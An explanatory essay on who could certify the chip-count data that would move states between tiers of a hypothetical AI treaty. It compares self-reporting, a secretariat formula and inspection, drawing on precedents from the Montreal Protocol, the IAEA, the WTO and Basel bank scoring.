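# Who certifies the data behind automatic reclassification in an AI treaty

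## What would have to be certified, and who could do it

A tiered treaty sorts its member states into tiers, each with its own duties. In a treaty on artificial intelligence, the tiers would most likely depend on computing power, because developers of the most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, and chips are easier to count than data or algorithms. A lower-tier state might only have to file a yearly report, while an upper-tier state might also have to admit inspectors and license its largest data centres.

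States keep buying chips, so the treaty needs a way to change their tiers. If members voted on each change, a state facing heavier duties would have strong reason to block the vote or bargain to avoid it. Automatic reclassification replaces the vote with a threshold fixed in advance, and a state changes tier when its certified figure crosses that threshold. Certifying a figure means declaring it good enough to have legal effect, and the certifier is the person or body whose figure counts under the treaty.

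Suppose the upper tier begins at 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power explained below, and State A declares 820,000 as of 31 December. If the certifier accepts the declaration, State A stays in the lower tier. If the certifier arrives at 1,010,000 instead, State A takes on the duties of the upper tier without a vote. If checking takes eighteen months, State A has the lighter duties for that time, whatever the certifier finds. To declare 820,000, a state with a true total just over the threshold would have to leave out about 18 percent of its chips.

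The certifier only finds a fact, but the treaty ties duties to that fact, so the certifier in effect decides when State A's obligations change. State A would like the finding to be low and its rivals would like it to be high, so neither will leave the choice of certifier to statisticians alone.

### The nearest drafts and studies

No such treaty exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what chip-based controls can deliver, places international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. At their Shenzhen meeting in November, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes'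 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should have a part in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these reported commitments requires either state to count its chips.

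*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty. It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards AI far beyond human ability as an extinction threat. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council, with a technical body under them to run the agreement. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires a report and an approval before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Each party has 120 days to bring every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Each party must also give the technical body a register of those clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every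 90 days. Other articles track new chips from the factory to the data centre, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and deny chips to states outside the agreement.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement is missing. Their thresholds also classify training runs and chip clusters, whereas a tiered treaty would classify states. The register is the useful part here because it is close to the declaration State A would have to file, and adding up its entries would give most of a national total.

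*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which AI agreements states could check each other on. It makes several worst-case assumptions, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work anyway. Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on what data centres compute are impossible to verify today but could be verified after five years of serious effort. They also find that satellites and intelligence can show one state the broad shape of another's computing and power infrastructure, but cannot reliably show what the machines are working on. A treaty could base its tiers on either the infrastructure or the work done on it.

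### National compute holdings

National compute holdings are the AI computing hardware counted as a state's under the treaty's rules. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip, of the same computing power. Scher and colleagues fix it at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or a "total processing performance" of 15,840. The formula for the second figure is

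total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number).

The formula includes a 2 because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. A chip that scores 7,920 counts as half an H100. A state with 50,000 H100s and 100,000 of those weaker chips therefore holds 100,000 H100-equivalents.

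The unit measures theoretical speed and ignores memory and networking, so the total overstates the practical performance of chips with fast arithmetic and poor memory. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider speed more important than the other factors. That seems reasonable for a first treaty, though a state whose chips have weak memory may disagree.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. If each chip were equivalent to one H100, which is only roughly right, the invented line would be about a twentieth of the world's stock.

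The conversion is the easy part. The harder part is the phrase "counted as a state's".

A treaty could count the chips inside a country's borders, following the territorial principle that a state has authority over what happens on its soil. But a state can also claim authority over its own companies abroad, under the nationality principle, and counting that way gives very different totals. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, the paper's stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56 percent. These are first estimates from public documents, and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half the projects.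 Even so, if a treaty switched from location to nationality, roughly half of the capacity outside the United States could be counted as American.

State A might be above the threshold under one rule and below it under the other. "Nationality" is also ambiguous, because the owner of a building, the owner of the chips and the company that runs them may come from three countries. Richardson and colleagues found that 537 of their 775 projects involved a foreign government or company in some role.

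The treaty also has to settle whether rented chips count toward the state that hosts them or the renter's state. A company in State B can rent chips in State A through a cloud service and train a model there without owning any hardware. If the chips count only toward the host, State B can stay in the lower tier and still do upper-tier work. If they count toward the renter's state, the certifier needs the cloud companies' customer records and a rule for short contracts, such as those lasting a week. American export policy already addresses rented capacity. In November 2026, AsiaOne reported, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

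Leaving out the chips that armed forces and intelligence services run would let any state avoid counting hardware by placing it in that category. But if those chips are included, somebody outside the state has to learn at least their total. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, since the openness that shows compliance may also make a state less safe, and they treat it as the central political obstacle for some agreements.

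The treaty also has to specify whether chips that are not running count. A chip in a warehouse on 31 December can be running by February, so if only installed chips counted, a state would have a reason to delay installation until the new year. Scher and colleagues count broken, surplus and retired chips as working until the technical body has certified their destruction. This closes the loophole, but the total then overstates what a state can run.

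Finally, the draft excludes sets of chips at or below 16 H100-equivalents. A set at that limit cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own one. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to specialised AI chips, leaving out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Both choices are sensible, and both mean that a certified total always covers less than all computing power.

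### The size of training runs

A treaty could ignore hardware and look at what a state's developers do with it. The usual measure is FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total used measures the size of a training run, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. FLOP per second, by contrast, is a speed, and H100-equivalents belong with the speeds. The two connect through time:

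FLOP used = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds.

Scher and colleagues use this relation to choose their thresholds. Sixteen H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. State A's 820,000 H100-equivalents, working on 16-bit numbers at half speed, would reach 10²⁴ in about 41 minutes. No developer could use all of a country's chips for one job, but the figure shows why the parties to a treaty might want to know both how many chips a state holds and how much computation it has done. The first indicates what the state could do, but is a poor guide to the second.

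*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the many thresholds, measured in FLOP, that governments and researchers have already proposed. Proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models above 10²⁵, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. All of these thresholds classify models. To classify states, a treaty would need a further rule, such as the largest single run in a year, the number of runs above some size, or the sum of all training. A largest-run rule would give states a reason to split their work into smaller runs, which a sum would avoid.

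Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether a training run includes only the initial training or also the later refinement of a model and even its everyday use. Scher and colleagues include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and set a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of finished models. They also have to specify how to count operations, because chips do more of them per second on shorter numbers. Their rule uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will soon be able to spread one large run over several distant data centres at little cost, and a run spread over three countries has no obvious home country.

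The main practical objection to using training runs for automatic reclassification is that they are hard to verify. An inspector can recount chips, but a finished run leaves logs, which are controlled by the state that may want to hide it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training among the tools that do not yet exist in a form fit for regulation. Chip holdings are therefore the better measure for a first treaty, which is why State A's threshold is set in H100-equivalents.

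Whichever quantity the treaty uses, the line may also move. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, and Scholefield and colleagues cite one argument for revising training thresholds as often as every couple of months. If the parties lowered State A's line to 800,000, State A would change tier without buying a chip. Setting the line is separate from certifying the figure, and a body that did both would have a great deal of power.

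### Four tasks and five candidates

Certification sounds like a single act, but State A's 820,000 would go through four tasks before it had legal effect.

Somebody has to gather chip counts by type, place and owner as of 31 December, and somebody has to check them against other evidence, such as a site visit or a seller's shipping records. Somebody then has to convert each chip to H100-equivalents, apply the rules on foreign owners and stored chips, and compare the sum with 1,000,000. Finally, somebody has to declare the result binding. A missing warehouse is a collection error that good checking might catch, while a wrong conversion factor is a calculation error that would distort every state's total, even if all the declarations were honest.

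There are five serious candidates for certifying the data. States could report their own data, and the treaty could accept it unchecked. A secretariat, the permanent staff that serves a treaty's member states, could apply an agreed formula to the data states submit. An independent inspectorate could check on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Another independent body could review how each state produces its statistics, as the International Monetary Fund does. Or the treaty could rely on compute trackers, which are companies and research groups, such as Epoch AI, that estimate from outside who holds AI computing power.

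| Candidate | Collects | Checks | Calculates | Declares binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States themselves | Each state | Each state, with objections from others | Each state | Each state, by filing |
| Secretariat | States | Secretariat, for gaps and inconsistencies | Secretariat | Secretariat |
| Inspectorate on the nuclear model | States, with inspectors' own measurements | Inspectors, on site | Inspectorate | Inspectorate, or a council that acts on its finding |
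| Statistical surveillance on the IMF model | States | Reviewers, who examine methods and records | States | Reviewing body, by accepting the state's statistics |
| Compute trackers | Trackers, from public sources | Trackers, against other evidence | Trackers | Nobody, unless the treaty adopts their estimate |

The entries show the simplest version of each model, and a real treaty could mix them. State A might collect the data, inspectors might check it, a secretariat might do the calculation and a council of members might declare the result. Reclassification would then depend on the declaration in the last column. If inspectors and the secretariat both arrive at 1,010,000 but the council never meets to declare it, State A remains in the lower tier, and the members have in effect brought back the vote that automatic reclassification was supposed to remove.

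## The case for letting states report their own figures

Self-reporting is the simplest of the five arrangements. State A's declaration of 820,000 H100-equivalents takes legal effect once filed, and no outsider counts the chips.

Many AI chips sit in private data centres, and a treaty body has no authority over the companies that run them. A government can order a cloud company to disclose how many chips it has, fine it for a false report, and check the figure against customs and tax records. It can also count the chips its armed forces run without giving foreigners access to them. Most of the raw numbers will therefore have to come from governments, no matter who certifies the total.

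Self-reporting is also cheap. The treaty that bans biological weapons has 189 member states and a support unit of four people, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The IAEA, which does send inspectors, carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. The two bodies do very different jobs, but states could set up a small support unit for a new treaty much sooner than an inspectorate.

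The best argument for self-reporting is probably that it intrudes less on sovereignty. A government that would never admit inspectors to a data centre used by its military might still sign a treaty that only requires it to report a number. If the choice is between self-reporting with both the United States and China in the treaty and inspections with one of them outside it, self-reporting may well produce more information.

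Supporters of self-reporting can also point out that nearly every verification system starts from declarations. In nuclear safeguards, according to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a state measures the nuclear material it receives, produces, ships and loses, and reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors then verify the report. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated checks built into chips to take a few years. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, it suggests starting with simpler methods such as self-reporting and tamper-resistant digital records, but adds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

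These precedents support letting states collect the data, but they are much weaker support for letting states certify it, because nuclear inspectors start from a state's declaration and then check it.

### What a state would declare

An AI declaration would need at least four kinds of entry.

| Item | What the state would enter | What the entry is for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | For each site: address, chip types, number of each, serial numbers, and whether the chips are running, stored or broken | Producing the national total in H100-equivalents |
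| Owners and users | Owner of the building, owner of the chips, operator and large renters, with the home country of each | Deciding which state's total includes the chips |
| Transfers | Chips received, shipped and retired since the last declaration, with dates and the other party's name | Explaining the change since the last total |
| Training runs | Site, date and FLOP of each run above a reporting line | Showing how developers used the chips |

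The first row is close to the register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A government may struggle to fill in the second row. It can compel a data-centre company in its territory to name its customers, but a customer may be a shell company whose real owners are abroad.

The transfers link one year's figure to the next. If State A began the year with 610,000 H100-equivalents, received 260,000, shipped 30,000 abroad and retired 20,000, it should end with 820,000. Without those entries, the certifier would see a rise of 210,000 without knowing what caused it.

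A published template for self-reporting already exists for training runs. *Article IV* on the website If Anyone Builds It, part of a draft treaty closely related to that of Scher and colleagues, sets the same band for advance reports, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. The report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The party must also give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to the training data, and the staff can refuse the run if that access is inadequate. If they do not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, though they can extend the period by giving notice. A party that discovers a run above the legal limit must report and halt it.

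That procedure suits a ban, where the technical staff need to know about a dangerous run before it starts. Using it for classification would create a lot of paperwork. A thousand H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed pass 10²² FLOP in under six hours, so a country with hundreds of thousands of them could generate several reports a day. A tiered treaty could use a yearly list of runs above a much higher threshold, because a state's tier does not depend on whether the certifier learns of a run in advance.

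The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way to get a second record of each large training run. The developer would notify its government or an international body beforehand, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. Both companies might still answer to the same government, so this would help a government that wants accurate figures more than it would restrain one that doesn't.

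The training entries also provide a rough check on the inventory. At full speed, 820,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁸ operations on 16-bit numbers in a year. If State A's reported runs for the year added up to 4 × 10²⁸ operations, it had undeclared chips, or its developers had rented capacity abroad or used numbers shorter than 16 bits. But a state that hides a data centre will presumably also hide the runs inside it, so this check is more likely to reveal careless reporting than fraud.

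### Whether states file their reports

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. Each party reports how much of each controlled substance it produced, imported, exported and destroyed, and the treaty limits the consumption calculated from these figures. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Secretariat* (2026), dated 28 August, shows that 197 of the 198 parties, all except Armenia, had reported for 2024. The record is complete for 1986 to 2023.

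The record on timeliness is weaker. Parties have nine months after the end of the year to report, and only 170 of 198 met the deadline of 30 September 2025. That is a decline from the 2017 data, which 190 of 197 parties reported on time. Only 74 had reported by 30 June 2025, a date the parties encourage but do not require. If an AI treaty had the same membership and reporting rates, 28 states would have no current figure nine months after the period it was meant to cover.

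Some governments report figures that count against them. Mali reported that its 2025 consumption of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that the protocol also limits, was almost four times the permitted amount. Five other developing countries reported 2025 figures above a limit. These reports are evidence against the view that every state adjusts its numbers in its own favour.

Some of the figures that states report later turn out to be wrong. The secretariat lists eight possible breaches for 2024 that members had not yet considered, and five of them disappeared when the parties corrected their own data.

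| Party | First figure | Corrected figure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eritrea | 169,266 | 169,245 | 169,249 |
| Mozambique | 1,184,182 | 652,110 | 655,255 |
| Namibia | 916,622 | 600,368 | 774,924 |
| Uganda | 94,318 | 35,728 | 39,432 |

The figures are hydrofluorocarbon consumption in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Mozambique cut its figure by 45 percent, to half a percent below its limit, and Eritrea ended four tonnes below its own. The fifth party, Sri Lanka, had reported consuming 34 tonnes of methyl bromide, a fumigant, weighted by its power to deplete ozone. It then showed that the gas had gone to permitted quarantine and pre-shipment uses.

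None of this proves bad faith. A party whose first figure breaks a limit has to explain itself, so it rechecks its records, while a party whose mistake leaves it safely under the limit has no such reason to. Even if every government is honest, corrections will therefore tend to remove errors that put states over a limit and leave those that keep them under it. An AI treaty that relied on self-reporting would have the same bias near 1,000,000, unless someone also questioned the states that reported 950,000.

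The Biological Weapons Convention has a much weaker record. It has no organisation to implement it, and in 1986 its members agreed instead to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures. These reports, due on 15 April, now cover research centres and biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publication, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023, the first year above a hundred, and 113 in 2024. The convention's support unit calls 113 a record and had received another 108 by 12 September 2025. Nearly forty years after the reports began, about two-fifths of the members still do not send one.

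The reports that do arrive are hard to use. CBW Events describes broad agreement that they contain too little detail to assess whether a state is complying. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, adds that the reports may be incomplete or inaccurate, that they receive too little analysis, and that access to many of them is restricted. Improving them is difficult because shorter forms might bring in more states but less information, and longer forms the reverse. CBW Events also suggests that some governments may not file because they cannot see what the reports achieve.

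This last explanation fits the contrast with the ozone treaty. Governments report tonnages under that treaty, and a secretariat compares the total with a limit. Reports under the biological weapons treaty are largely descriptive, and no treaty body judges them. The two treaties differ in too many other ways to establish the cause, but the comparison favours a short numerical form with a definite use. A chip inventory could take that form, but its entry for military data centres would be closer to a report on a biological defence programme, and governments might treat it the same way.

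A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that doubts another member's compliance can ask for consultations or request an investigation by the UN Security Council. The Security Council route would be of little use in an AI treaty, because the United States and China, the states most likely to be in the upper tier, both have a veto on the Council.

### A light tier that states leave by their own report

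The IAEA has half a century of experience with states volunteering for heavier duties, which goes further than filing a yearly return. Its Small Quantities Protocol, standardised in 1974, is added to the safeguards agreements of countries with little or no nuclear material and suspends most of the ordinary duties. A state that expects to exceed the permitted quantities, or to bring nuclear material into a facility such as a reactor, must notify the agency, and the full duties then apply. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be a lower tier that a state leaves by reporting that it no longer qualifies.

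The original version left the agency almost no way to notice a state that kept quiet. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that this version suspended both the state's initial report on all its nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out verification there. The agency therefore had no opening figure and could not inspect. It would have received nothing from a state whether or not that state had outgrown its light duties.

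In September 2005 the agency's Board of Governors, a council of member states, decided that the protocol in this form was a weakness in the safeguards system. It approved a revised text that suspends fewer duties. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes the revised text as strengthening declarations and inspections. But the board could not impose it on states that already had the old text, so each of them had to agree through an exchange of letters.

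Twenty years later, most have agreed to the revised protocol. By 30 June 2025, 86 states had it in force and 13 still had the original. The IAEA no longer draws a safeguards conclusion for states with the original protocol. For 2024, it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. Bolivia and Saudi Arabia went further in 2024 and gave up their protocols altogether, which brought their suspended duties back into force.

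Supporters of self-reporting can fairly say that those two states left the light tier without an inspector forcing them. But the holdouts matter more for treaty design. If an AI treaty began with a lower tier that required only a notice on crossing the threshold, later members could find this inadequate and still need the consent of every state that benefited from it to change it. Lower-tier states should at least have to file a full opening inventory and accept that someone may check it. Both requirements are much easier to obtain before the treaty enters into force.

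### Reporting a figure and declaring a status

A looser treaty could let State A declare its tier directly instead of reporting a figure. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers global trade rules, similarly lets any member declare itself a developing country. Its agreements set no criteria for that status, though they contain 145 provisions that give developing countries special treatment, such as longer periods to carry out new rules.

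In January 2019, the United States attacked the practice of letting WTO members declare themselves developing countries. Its paper *An Undifferentiated WTO* (2019) listed Singapore, Qatar, Israel and South Korea among the wealthy members that claimed this status. China's income per person, adjusted for prices, had grown from $2,530 in 1995 to $14,354 in 2016 with no change in its category. Kazakhstan claimed the status for the first time to carry out a new agreement on customs procedures. The American complaint was partly about fairness to poorer countries, but mainly about bargaining. If large exporters can exempt themselves from what the members agree, other states have little reason to offer concessions.

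China, India, South Africa and Venezuela replied with different statistics the following month, in a paper reproduced in Raja's *The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries* (2019). American output per person was $59,531 in 2017, while the figures for China, India, South Africa and Brazil were all below $10,000, and the absolute gap had widened since 1995. They also argued that self-declaration was an established practice before the WTO existed, that developing countries had negotiated their special treatment and made concessions for it, and that many would not have joined otherwise. In their view, each country decides for itself whether, when and how far to use the special provisions. India's *General Council Meeting* (2020) later called the treatment "a treaty-embedded right".

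Hardly any of this dispute was about false data. Both sides cited public statistics, and better ones would not have resolved the disagreement, because the rules did not specify which statistic mattered or what followed from it. By contrast, the same organisation's category of least-developed countries follows criteria set by the United Nations, and the American paper contained no objection to how members enter it.

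An AI treaty should therefore ask states for figures and use a formula to determine their status. States will still argue over the formula. A populous country could propose counting chips per person, much as the four countries insisted on income per person, and the members would have to settle that when they write the treaty. After that, State A could no longer argue that 1,010,000 H100-equivalents do not make it an upper-tier state, and could contest its status only by reporting a different number.

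### How a threshold changes the figures

Large banks have faced this situation for more than a decade. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores the biggest banks each year on their size, complexity and links to the rest of the financial system, and has relied largely on year-end figures. A bank that scores 130 must hold extra capital equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. At 230 the requirement rises to 1.5 percent. A bank with €1 trillion of such assets that lowers its score from 235 to 225 therefore needs €5 billion less capital.

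Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, looked for signs that banks act on this incentive in how their scored activities change at year-end. Systemically important banks reduced a range of those activities at that time, which lowered their capital requirements. The reductions were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust, which is hard to explain as an ordinary seasonal lull. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed scoring banks on averages over the year instead.

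The banks did not need to falsify anything, because a loan that ends on 30 December and restarts in January is absent from the books on the 31st. An auditor who checked that day's books would find them correct.

Chips are harder to move than short-term loans, and State A could not cheaply dispose of 190,000 of them for a week. But it could ask suppliers to delay deliveries until January or, if rented chips count toward the renter's state, let cloud contracts abroad lapse over the new year. Averaging monthly figures would remove most of the benefit of such timing, but it would require twelve counts a year instead of one. It would not correct for a warehouse that State A leaves out every month.

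## The case for a treaty secretariat that applies an agreed formula

Under self-reporting, State A does the whole calculation, whereas a secretariat would take over every step after the count. The members would write the conversion rule, the ownership rule and the data source into the treaty. Each year the staff would apply the formula to the numbers and publish a list of states with their tiers.

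The main attraction of a formula is that members have to argue about it only once, before most of them know how close they will be to a tier threshold in ten years. After that the work is arithmetic, which a handful of people can do. Any government can repeat the calculation, so a secretariat that favoured one state would soon have to explain itself. Governments can also apply the formula to their own forecasts to anticipate a change of tier.

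The WTO generally lets members declare themselves developing countries, but one part of its law uses a formula instead, which the WTO secretariat has applied for more than twenty years.

### Annex VII(b) of the WTO subsidies agreement

The WTO's subsidies agreement bans export subsidies, benefits a company receives only if it exports. The least-developed countries are exempt. Annex VII(b) also exempts 20 other developing countries by name, each until its national income per head reaches $1,000 a year. A later correction added Honduras (Coppens, 2013, *How special is the Special and Differential Treatment under the SCM Agreement?*). For the listed countries, the exemption works like a lighter tier that a country leaves when its income reaches the threshold.

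The original text did not specify which year's dollars to use, or whether one year at the threshold was enough. Trade ministers settled both points at Doha in November 2001. The WTO's *Annex VII(b) of the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (2013), a three-page note by the secretariat, quotes their decision and applies it. A country loses the exemption once its income per head has reached $1,000 in constant 1990 dollars for three consecutive years. Even then, it keeps the exemption while its income per head in current dollars is below $1,000 on the World Bank's latest data.

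The ministers also planned for deadlock by giving members until 1 January 2003 to agree by consensus on how to calculate constant 1990 dollars. If they failed, a method proposed by the committee's chairman would apply, and it has applied ever since. An AI treaty should also set a deadline and a default method, because otherwise a state that benefits from the lower tier could stay there by rejecting every proposed method.

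The choice to measure income in constant dollars, which strip out inflation, had a larger effect than anything the secretariat did afterwards. In 2011, 19 of the 21 countries had incomes above $1,000 in current dollars, but only five had passed the test in constant dollars. The other 14 were still exempt only because the test used constant dollars.

The 2013 note covers the years 2009 to 2011. These are some of its figures, in dollars per head:

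| Country | 2009 (1990 dollars) | 2010 (1990 dollars) | 2011 (1990 dollars) | 2011 (current dollars) | Still exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1,023 | 1,041 | 1,066 | 2,930 | No |
| Philippines | 1,052 | 1,100 | 1,126 | 2,367 | No |
| Guyana | 1,003 | 1,013 | 928 | 3,246 | Yes |
| Sri Lanka | 989 | 1,039 | 1,153 | 2,805 | Yes |
| India | 871 | 926 | 966 | 1,521 | Yes |

Egypt was above the line in all three years and had no exemption. The Dominican Republic, Guatemala and Morocco were the other three countries no longer on the list. Guyana was above the line in two years but fell below it in the third and stayed exempt. Sri Lanka was richer than Egypt by 2011 but kept its exemption because its 2009 figure was $11 below the line.

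The three-year rule prevents one unusual year from changing a country's duties. It works for incomes, which usually grow by a few percent a year, but would work badly for chips. In the earlier example, State A's holdings grew 34 percent in a year, from 610,000 to 820,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, State A would hold 1.10 million a year later, then 1.48 million, then 1.99 million. At its third year-end above the threshold, it would still be in the lower tier despite holding almost twice the threshold amount.

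The formula also covers only the countries on the list. Coppens notes that Vietnam, which joined the WTO later, could not use the exemption even though its income was below the threshold. A listed country regains the exemption if its income falls back below $1,000. An AI treaty would also need to reclassify countries in both directions, but its formula would need to cover every member.

### Freezing the old figures

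The secretariat does not recalculate each country's whole history every year. It starts from a fixed set of values for 1990 to 1999 and extends them with growth rates:

income in one year = income in the previous year × (1 + real growth per head).

Growth of about 4.3 percent, for example, took India from 926 in 2010 to 966 in 2011.

The chairman's method freezes the values for the 1990s, so later revisions of the data do not change them. Statisticians often revise old income data, and without the freeze a country could lose its exemption because someone re-estimated its 1994 output. The 2013 note also reused the 2009 and 2010 figures from the previous year's note.

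The drawback is that an error in the starting value carries into every later year, because each year's figure is a multiple of the one before. If Egypt's frozen value for 1999 were 3 percent too high, its correct figure for 2009 would be about 993, and Egypt would not have met the three-year test in the 2013 note. The members accepted that risk to have a fixed number.

A chip treaty would have less need for such a freeze. State A counts its stock afresh each year, so an error in this year's total need not carry over into the next. The treaty should, however, fix the conversion factor for each type of chip in advance, since changing it could reclassify several states at once.

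The yearly calculation continues. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* reports that the subsidies committee asked in October 2025 for the same calculation for all WTO members, and that the secretariat supplied it. A request at a meeting was enough to extend the calculation from 21 countries to the whole membership. The committee had more trouble with reports that members write themselves. Nineteen countries with a separate, temporary exemption had to end their export subsidies by the end of 2015, and four of them still had not sent their final notifications.

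### India's crossing and the dispute over it

India crossed the $1,000 threshold a few years after the 2013 note. The secretariat's notes of July 2017 and April 2018 put its income per head above that level for 2013 to 2015 and again for 2014 to 2016. The United States brought a complaint, DS541, against five Indian schemes. Most of them gave exporters relief from taxes and customs duties, and one gave them credits that they could sell or use to pay what they owed the government. The WTO's *India* (2019) is the report of the panel, the first stage of a WTO dispute.

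India accepted that it had left Annex VII(b) and did not contest the income figures, but it disputed the deadline for ending its export subsidies. The agreement gave developing countries outside the annex "eight years from the date of entry into force of the WTO Agreement" to end theirs. India said its eight years began when it left the annex, and so would run from 2017 to 2025. The United States said the period began for everyone on 1 January 1995 and had expired on 1 January 2003.

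India argued that it was unfair to give countries that were already richer in 1995 eight years to adjust, but give none to a poorer country that crossed the threshold later. Egypt and Sri Lanka supported this argument. The panel answered that India had been exempt for longer than the richer countries, with no duty to reduce its subsidies during that time. It added that members had known about the three-year rule since 2001, so the change was not sudden.

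The panel agreed with the United States on the text. India had anticipated the gap and in 2011 joined four other countries in proposing an eight-year period that would start when a country left the list, but the members never adopted it. Coppens had already concluded that the proposal would amend the agreement rather than clarify it.

The secretariat's figures were the reason India's status had changed, but the panel never tested them because both sides treated the change as "an undisputed fact". This is good evidence for the formula, because a large country lost a valuable exemption through a calculation and did not dispute the calculation, though it disputed almost everything else.

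But the case leaves open what would happen if a state challenged the secretariat's figure. The panel placed the burden of proof on the United States, as the complainant, so if India had disputed its income, the United States would have had to prove that India had crossed the threshold. It would presumably have relied on the secretariat's notes, and a panel might have wanted to check them. State A could use such a challenge to gain time. An AI treaty should therefore specify whether the secretariat's figure is final and, if it is not, who hears the challenge and which tier applies in the meantime.

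Any adjustment period should also run from the date of certification. The United States asked for India's subsidies to end within 90 days of the ruling's adoption. A state that enters the upper tier may have to pass a licensing law and prepare its data centres for inspectors. An adjustment period that began when the treaty took effect would be useless to a state that entered the tier ten years later.

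### When the secretariat calculates only on request

Article 27.6 of the same subsidies agreement has another trigger, which applies to single products and has worked much less well. When a developing country's exports of a product reach 3.25 percent of world trade in that product for two consecutive years, the country has to phase out its export subsidies for it. Countries on the Annex VII list have eight years to do so.

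This test relies on the exporting country notifying the WTO that it has reached 3.25 percent, or on another member asking the secretariat to compute the share, rather than on a yearly calculation. Notification is also self-reporting, with the usual weakness that the country loses something by sending it. A request requires a rival willing to single the country out. For countries on the Annex VII list, Coppens counted only two requests by 2013, both from the United States and both about India's textiles and clothing.

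The March 2010 calculation showed that Indian textiles had met the test at the end of 2006. India still declined to start phasing out its subsidies, because two terms in the formula were unclear. One was "world trade", which might or might not include trade between EU countries. Including it makes the world total larger and India's share smaller. The other was "product", which the agreement defines as "a section heading". The international customs classification has broad sections and much narrower headings, but nothing called a section heading. The French and Spanish texts suggest that headings were meant, while former negotiators apparently had sections in mind.

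The secretariat did the calculation both with and without trade inside the EU, and for both sections and headings. It did not choose between the readings, because its job is only to calculate. India's textiles exceeded the threshold even when counted as a whole section with trade inside the EU included, the combination that made the threshold hardest to reach. Coppens calls India's refusal tactical, which seems right. The ambiguity affected which products the phase-out would cover, and perhaps when it began, but India could use it to delay the entire phase-out.

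India met both triggers, and the same staff were involved in each. It accepted the income test, which had a fixed method and was calculated every year, but resisted the export test, which left key terms unsettled and was calculated only when a rival asked.

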